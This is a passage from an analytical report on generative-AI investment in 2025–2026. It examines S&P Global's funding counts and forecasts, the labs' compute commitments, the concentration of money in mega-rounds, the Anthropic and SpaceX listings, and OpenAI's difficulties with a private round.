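The 95% figure overstates how often pilots fail. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organisations deploying them. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, because they recommended the kind of adaptive, agent-based systems their group works on.

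Struta notes that MIT blamed the failures on how companies integrated the tools, not on the quality of the models. That explanation is encouraging for investors because companies can learn to integrate software. The growth in Anthropic's large customers since the report suggests that many companies found the tools worth paying for, though some may still be spending in the hope of benefits they haven't yet seen.

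### Can revenue catch up with the commitments?

In February 2026, S&P Global argued that frontier labs had committed to spending "multiples of even their most optimistic long-term revenue forecasts" and that their revenue would probably never fully catch up. Its main example was OpenAI, which had committed to spending an estimated $1 trillion or more on infrastructure over ten years, while its annual revenue "totaled $20 billion in early 2025".

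The early 2025 date that S&P Global gives for OpenAI's revenue of $20 billion a year is almost certainly wrong. S&P Global probably meant the start of 2026. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $27 billion a year. If it had been earning $20 billion a year in early 2025, its revenue would have grown by only about a third in more than a year, which is hard to believe of a company that then grew by nearly half in a single quarter.

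The 2% figure is also misleading because it compares ten years of spending with one year of revenue. Spending $1 trillion over ten years averages $100 billion a year, so revenue of $20 billion would cover a fifth of it. At the $50 billion annual rate of November 2026, OpenAI could cover half if it spent its revenue on nothing else. S&P Global's concern still holds, but the gap between revenue and spending is much smaller than the original figures suggest.

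In November 2025, S&P Global forecast that the whole GenAI software market would reach $103 billion in annual revenue by 2029, and compared this with studies suggesting that the industry would need trillions of dollars a year to pay for its computing. Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue and OpenAI's November run rate already total about $96 billion. S&P may define revenue differently from the labs, but it clearly underestimated demand. Revenue is still far below the trillions the industry may need.

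Anthropic has large commitments too. Tully counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70%, or $441 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic paid the $441 billion evenly over ten years, for example, it would owe about $44 billion a year. That is nearly as much as its annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and about twice what it was then spending on computing.

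Anthropic, however, held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully, and Mowshowitz points out that it had spent very little of the money it had raised. It could survive a few disappointing years, but probably not a decade. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

Debt makes a slowdown more dangerous for the labs. S&P Global describes both loans secured by AI chips and long-term obligations that don't appear as ordinary debt in a company's accounts. If demand weakens or prices fall, a lab still has to make the payments while the chips lose value. It may then have to sell shares at a low price or merge with a competitor.

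S&P's outlook was mixed. In the same month that it warned about commitments, S&P Global advertised a webinar by saying that the outlook for GenAI funding in 2026 "remains constructive". The two views are compatible because investors can keep funding labs for some time before anybody knows whether revenue will catch up.

### The risk of relying on a few companies

Investors have been putting a growing share of their AI funding into very large rounds. S&P Global (2026) found that private equity-backed rounds of $1 billion or more made up about 41% of AI funding in 2024, 55% in 2025 and nearly 86% in the first quarter of 2026.

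OpenAI's $122 billion round, which made up almost 60% of AI funding in that quarter, accounts for much of the last increase. Without it, the largest rounds would have taken about two thirds of the money, still more than in 2025. But a single quarter is a short period to compare with whole years, since one deal can change the result so much.

Concentration can be a problem for limited partners, who often invest with several fund managers to spread their risk. Suppose a pension fund gives $100 million to each of five managers, and three of them each put $20 million into Anthropic. The pension fund now has 12% of its $500 million in one company, although it never decided to invest that much. Darius Craton of Raymond James, who helps funds raise money from institutions, told S&P Global that a limited partner who wanted 10% of its money in an investment could end up with 15% or 20%. Managers don't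 prevent this, because each one considers only its own fund.

Craton advised limited partners to check their managers' quarterly reports for companies held by more than one manager, and to ask questions if two managers value the same company differently. Such overlaps are probably common. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz joined 12 of the billion-dollar AI rounds between January 2025 and March 2026, Sequoia joined eight and Lightspeed seven.

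Kirsten Morin, head of venture capital at the investment firm HighVista Strategies, disagreed. She told S&P Global that concentration is good for investors because the leading companies are the most likely to go public or be acquired, which is how venture funds get their money back.

The front-runners of early 2024 partly support both sides. Most had stalled by 2026, so investors who backed the whole group mostly chose badly. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already ahead and have stayed ahead, which fits Morin's argument. Even if Morin is right about the leaders, Craton's advice still applies, because a pension fund can pick a good company and still invest more in it than it can afford to lose.

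## What has happened to funding since?

S&P counted $217.7 billion in funding for GenAI application companies in the first half of 2026. About $148 billion of that came in the first quarter, beating the full-year record set in 2025 by at least a third, even using the higher 2025 total of about $109 billion that S&P's July figures imply. OpenAI's round alone would have broken the record. Companies raised about $70 billion from 18 deals in the second quarter.

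Private funding has fallen since then, and two of the three largest labs now raise money on the stock market. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI is still private and was struggling in early December to complete a much smaller round.

### The deals of early 2026

| Month | Company | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | $20 billion | Only $7.5 billion in shares, the rest in loans |
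| February | Anthropic | $30 billion | Includes part of the Microsoft and NVIDIA money announced in 2025 |
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion | S&P gives $120 billion |
| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | Most of S&P's second-quarter total |

OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion in March, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). That was nearly three times its valuation a year earlier. Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, reports that Anthropic then became the most valuable company on Crunchbase's list of private companies, so its valuation was presumably above $852 billion, up from $183 billion the previous September.

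EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) dates OpenAI's round to March and describes the $122 billion as investor commitments. S&P counted the whole round in the first quarter. CB Insights says it counts money when it is paid, which would put any later instalments in later quarters.

Using S&P's figure for OpenAI, the three first-quarter deals add up to $170 billion, which is $22 billion more than S&P's total for that quarter. S&P may have left out xAI's $12.5 billion in loans. It may also have left the Microsoft and NVIDIA money out of Anthropic's February round to avoid counting it twice. Together, these omissions would explain the difference if the Microsoft and NVIDIA money made up at least $10 billion of the round.

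S&P's second-quarter total also looks incomplete. Subtracting Anthropic's $65 billion leaves about $5 billion for the other 17 deals, but Crunchbase counted seven frontier labs with rounds of $1 billion or more that quarter. They included the Chinese labs DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot, and Britain's Ineffable Intelligence. If Anthropic was one of the seven, the other six raised at least $6 billion, so S&P probably left some of them out.

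Crunchbase's total for OpenAI and Anthropic in the first half is $217 billion, almost the same as S&P's total for the whole category. The match is a coincidence, since Crunchbase's figure equals the face value of the two companies' three rounds, while S&P's is meant to include other companies.

### S&P's forecast of a peak

In July 2026, Struta told an S&P webinar that private GenAI funding had very probably peaked for now. S&P Global's *GenAI companies eye public markets after record private fundraises* (2026) says the main reason is that the leading labs had already tested how much private investors could supply. Since at least March, venture firms had been unable to afford the largest rounds. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to list, so they could seek their next very large sums from public investors.

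Struta qualified the forecast with "at least for a period", so a new record in 2028 would not refute it. The forecast can still be tested against funding in the rest of 2026.

S&P doesn't seem to have published a count for the third quarter, but Crunchbase's data show that funding can't have come close to the record. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that AI companies of every kind raised $102 billion that quarter, 64% of the $159 billion in venture funding across all industries. S&P had counted $148 billion for GenAI applications alone in the first quarter.

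The third quarter probably fell short of the second quarter's $70 billion as well. Its largest rounds, for Databricks and Safe Superintelligence, were $5 billion each, and S&P classes Databricks as infrastructure. Rounds of $1 billion or more, across all industries, totaled some $53 billion, about a third of venture funding.

KPMG's total for all venture capital in the quarter is slightly higher, at $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). If AI's share was the same as in Crunchbase's data, about $109 billion of that went to AI. KPMG has used PitchBook's data, in which venture funding was $138 billion in the last quarter of 2025. So the whole venture market was still about a quarter larger than when S&P announced its record.

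Most of the recent decline happened because no company raised another giant round. AI companies raised more than 70% of the $205 billion that Crunchbase counted in the second quarter, or at least $144 billion. Without Anthropic's $65 billion, they raised roughly $80 billion to $90 billion, less than AI companies raised in the third quarter. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more between July and September, up from 16 in the second quarter and 14 in the first. Struta was right about the total, but funding for AI companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic was still growing.

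The third-quarter figure will probably rise too, because Crunchbase's data ran only to October 2 and late disclosures had already increased its second-quarter total. International Business Times reports a fall of 25% to $159 billion, which implies that the second-quarter total had risen from $205 billion to about $212 billion.

### The move to the stock market

SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion, then raised $75 billion in June through its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. The purchase wasn't a funding round, and xAI can now get money from SpaceX without holding one. Some of the $75 billion may therefore pay for xAI's chips, but S&P's count of GenAI funding won't include that money.

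OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for IPOs by July, according to James. A confidential filing lets a company show its draft prospectus to the regulator and make changes before competitors and investors see it. Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that Anthropic published its filing on October 26. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19.

*Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. But investors had originally expected a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). A price can be above the range but below investors' original expectations because companies usually set the range shortly before the sale, when they have a better idea of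 demand.

Sources also differ on how much Anthropic raised. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives $81.3 billion, the largest amount ever for an IPO, while Faisal gives more than $100 billion. Part of the gap comes from an option that let the banks running the sale buy extra shares at the offer price. They bought all 147 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). At $83 each, the extra shares added $12.2 billion, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion. Faisal's figure may include other money or value the shares at their later market price.

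The banks' decision also removed a possible support for the share price. Banks typically sell the extra shares at the start and have to deliver them later. If the price falls, they can buy the shares on the market, which helps hold the price up. Once they take the shares from the company instead, they no longer need to buy any on the market.

OpenAI is further from going public. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" and that the IPO had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027.

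| Company | Position in early December 2026 | Latest fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Listed since June | $75 billion in its IPO |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 19 | $81.3 billion in its IPO, or about $93.5 billion with the extra shares |
| OpenAI | Private, with an IPO expected in the first half of 2027 | About $11 billion secured towards a private round of up to $20 billion |

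Shari Mager, who leads KPMG's work on national capital markets, said at S&P's July webinar that access to capital was "not really the primary reason for going public". Mager said private companies can already raise unprecedented amounts, so they list mainly to gain credibility, grow faster and have more sources of money in the long term. A listing also makes it easier for employees and early investors to sell their shares.

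That may be true of most large startups, but it fits the frontier labs poorly. Struta told the same webinar that the labs were reaching the limits of private funding, and Primack wrote that AI giants need more investment because their revenue isn't keeping pace with their spending. Anthropic wasn't short of cash when it listed, but it had signed computing contracts worth several times its cash holdings. Its IPO raised more than any of its private rounds.

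AI infrastructure companies are going public for a similar reason. James reports that specialised cloud providers raised billions in private markets in the first half of 2026, but that many infrastructure firms were turning to the stock market for the huge sums they needed. These firms also faced rising costs and an energy shortage.

### What a listing changes

The biggest change for outsiders is that a listed company must publish audited accounts. Private companies may also have auditors but can choose which figures to release. Before Anthropic's prospectus, the market had "only been able to guess at" its numbers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

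Without such accounts, OpenAI's finances remain uncertain. In the autumn the company cut the annualised revenue figure it had given investors by nearly $20 billion. Reports of its losses also differ. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter's operating loss, while another report put the third-quarter loss at $10.9 billion. The lower figure may leave out some costs, such as share-based pay. Audited accounts would show which costs each figure includes.

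Published accounts can still mislead someone who reads them quickly. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) put Anthropic's losses for the year at over $80 billion but did not mention the accounting charge that explains most of them. Because the accounts are published, anybody can now check this.

A listing also makes it harder for a company to hide a slowdown. Mager expected newly public AI companies to face more pressure to show a return on their spending, and thought sustaining growth would be among their hardest tasks. Investors can revalue a listed lab every trading day, not only when it raises money.

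Private funding totals will become a poorer measure of the industry as the largest labs go public. Anthropic's IPO raised more than all GenAI application companies together had raised in the second quarter of 2026, but private funding totals exclude it. They will also exclude any shares or bonds a lab sells after it goes public.

OpenAI and Anthropic raised almost all of the funding S&P counted for the first half of 2026. If both had already been on the stock market, the total would probably have been under $20 billion, less than the rest of the category raised in 2025. Someone who knew only that number might think investors had abandoned generative AI.

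The totals will still be useful for tracking smaller companies. In February 2026, S&P Global counted 239 AI companies that had become "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion, during the GenAI boom. But S&P will need to separate the smaller companies from the labs to compare 2027 with earlier years.

### The fall in AI shares

Shares tied to AI fell sharply from October. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Another fall on December 4 left it slightly below its November 5 level, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

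Investors worried that spending on data centres wouldn't earn enough. At S&P's July webinar, Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha, a research firm that S&P owns, said that major technology companies would spend about $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 and $850 billion in 2027. Chip makers depend on this spending, but at the end of October several large technology companies gave spending figures or forecasts below analysts' estimates, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Landymore also mentions fears of tougher regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

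The effect on private funding is clearest in OpenAI's latest round. On September 30, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (Rao, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the round. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI reduced the amount to about $20 billion a few days later because some investors had cut their commitments during the sell-off.

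OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by the start of November. Faisal reported the same amount a month later, so the round seems to have made little progress even though OpenAI gave investors more time. It had also planned to approach wealthy individuals, but one financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested.

Sources disagree about whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, but on a $20 billion round the difference is less than 2%. Either way, OpenAI was asking investors to pay nearly 50% more than in March. Their reluctance doesn't mean they thought the company was worth less than it was then.

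The sell-off can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic raised at least four times as much as OpenAI was seeking in the same poor market. Investors also complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was using up cash too quickly. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "the biggest loser" from Anthropic's IPO. Investors who want to own part of a frontier lab can now buy Anthropic shares, study its accounts and sell whenever they like, so OpenAI has to offer them a better reason to buy into a private round.

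The falling market seems to have limited Anthropic's gains. Its shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, but fell to around $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They closed at $97.17, about 13% below the opening price. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, and US share indexes reached seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

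OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence that falling share prices have held back listings. Altman announced the delay in September, before the sell-off, and Garfinkle reported that the markets were not the reason.

### Startups outside AI

Struta said in July that investors' willingness to fund software and fintech companies outside AI was "very low". Private investors take cues from the stock market, where many software companies have low valuations. Suppose investors buy a startup with $20 million in annual revenue for 15 times that, or $300 million. If similar listed companies trade at five times revenue, the startup would have to triple its revenue before the investors could sell at the price they paid. Slow growth would make that difficult, and the startup might lose some customers to AI in the meantime.

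Struta expected some business software to hold up better because companies build their operations around it and find it hard to replace. New AI tools would then probably run on top of the existing systems.

Startups outside AI haven't lost funding as a group, at least in Crunchbase's data. They raised about $57 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which matches their quarterly average for 2025, when they raised about $229 billion over the year. Nearly all of the growth in the total market went to AI.

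This doesn't contradict Struta, because the total covers far more than software. The aerospace and energy sectors each raised at least $10 billion in the third quarter. Some of those companies may also count as AI companies, but if most don't, they received a large part of the non-AI funding. Labels also complicate the comparison, because a software company that adds an AI feature and starts calling itself an AI company may have its funding counted under AI even though its business has hardly changed.

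Older startups may also be losing out to younger ones. Half of the money investors put into startups in the third quarter went to companies founded in 2022 or later. According to International Business Times, very large AI rounds change what investors regard as a good result, so a software company that raises a respectable $20 million can look like a disappointment.
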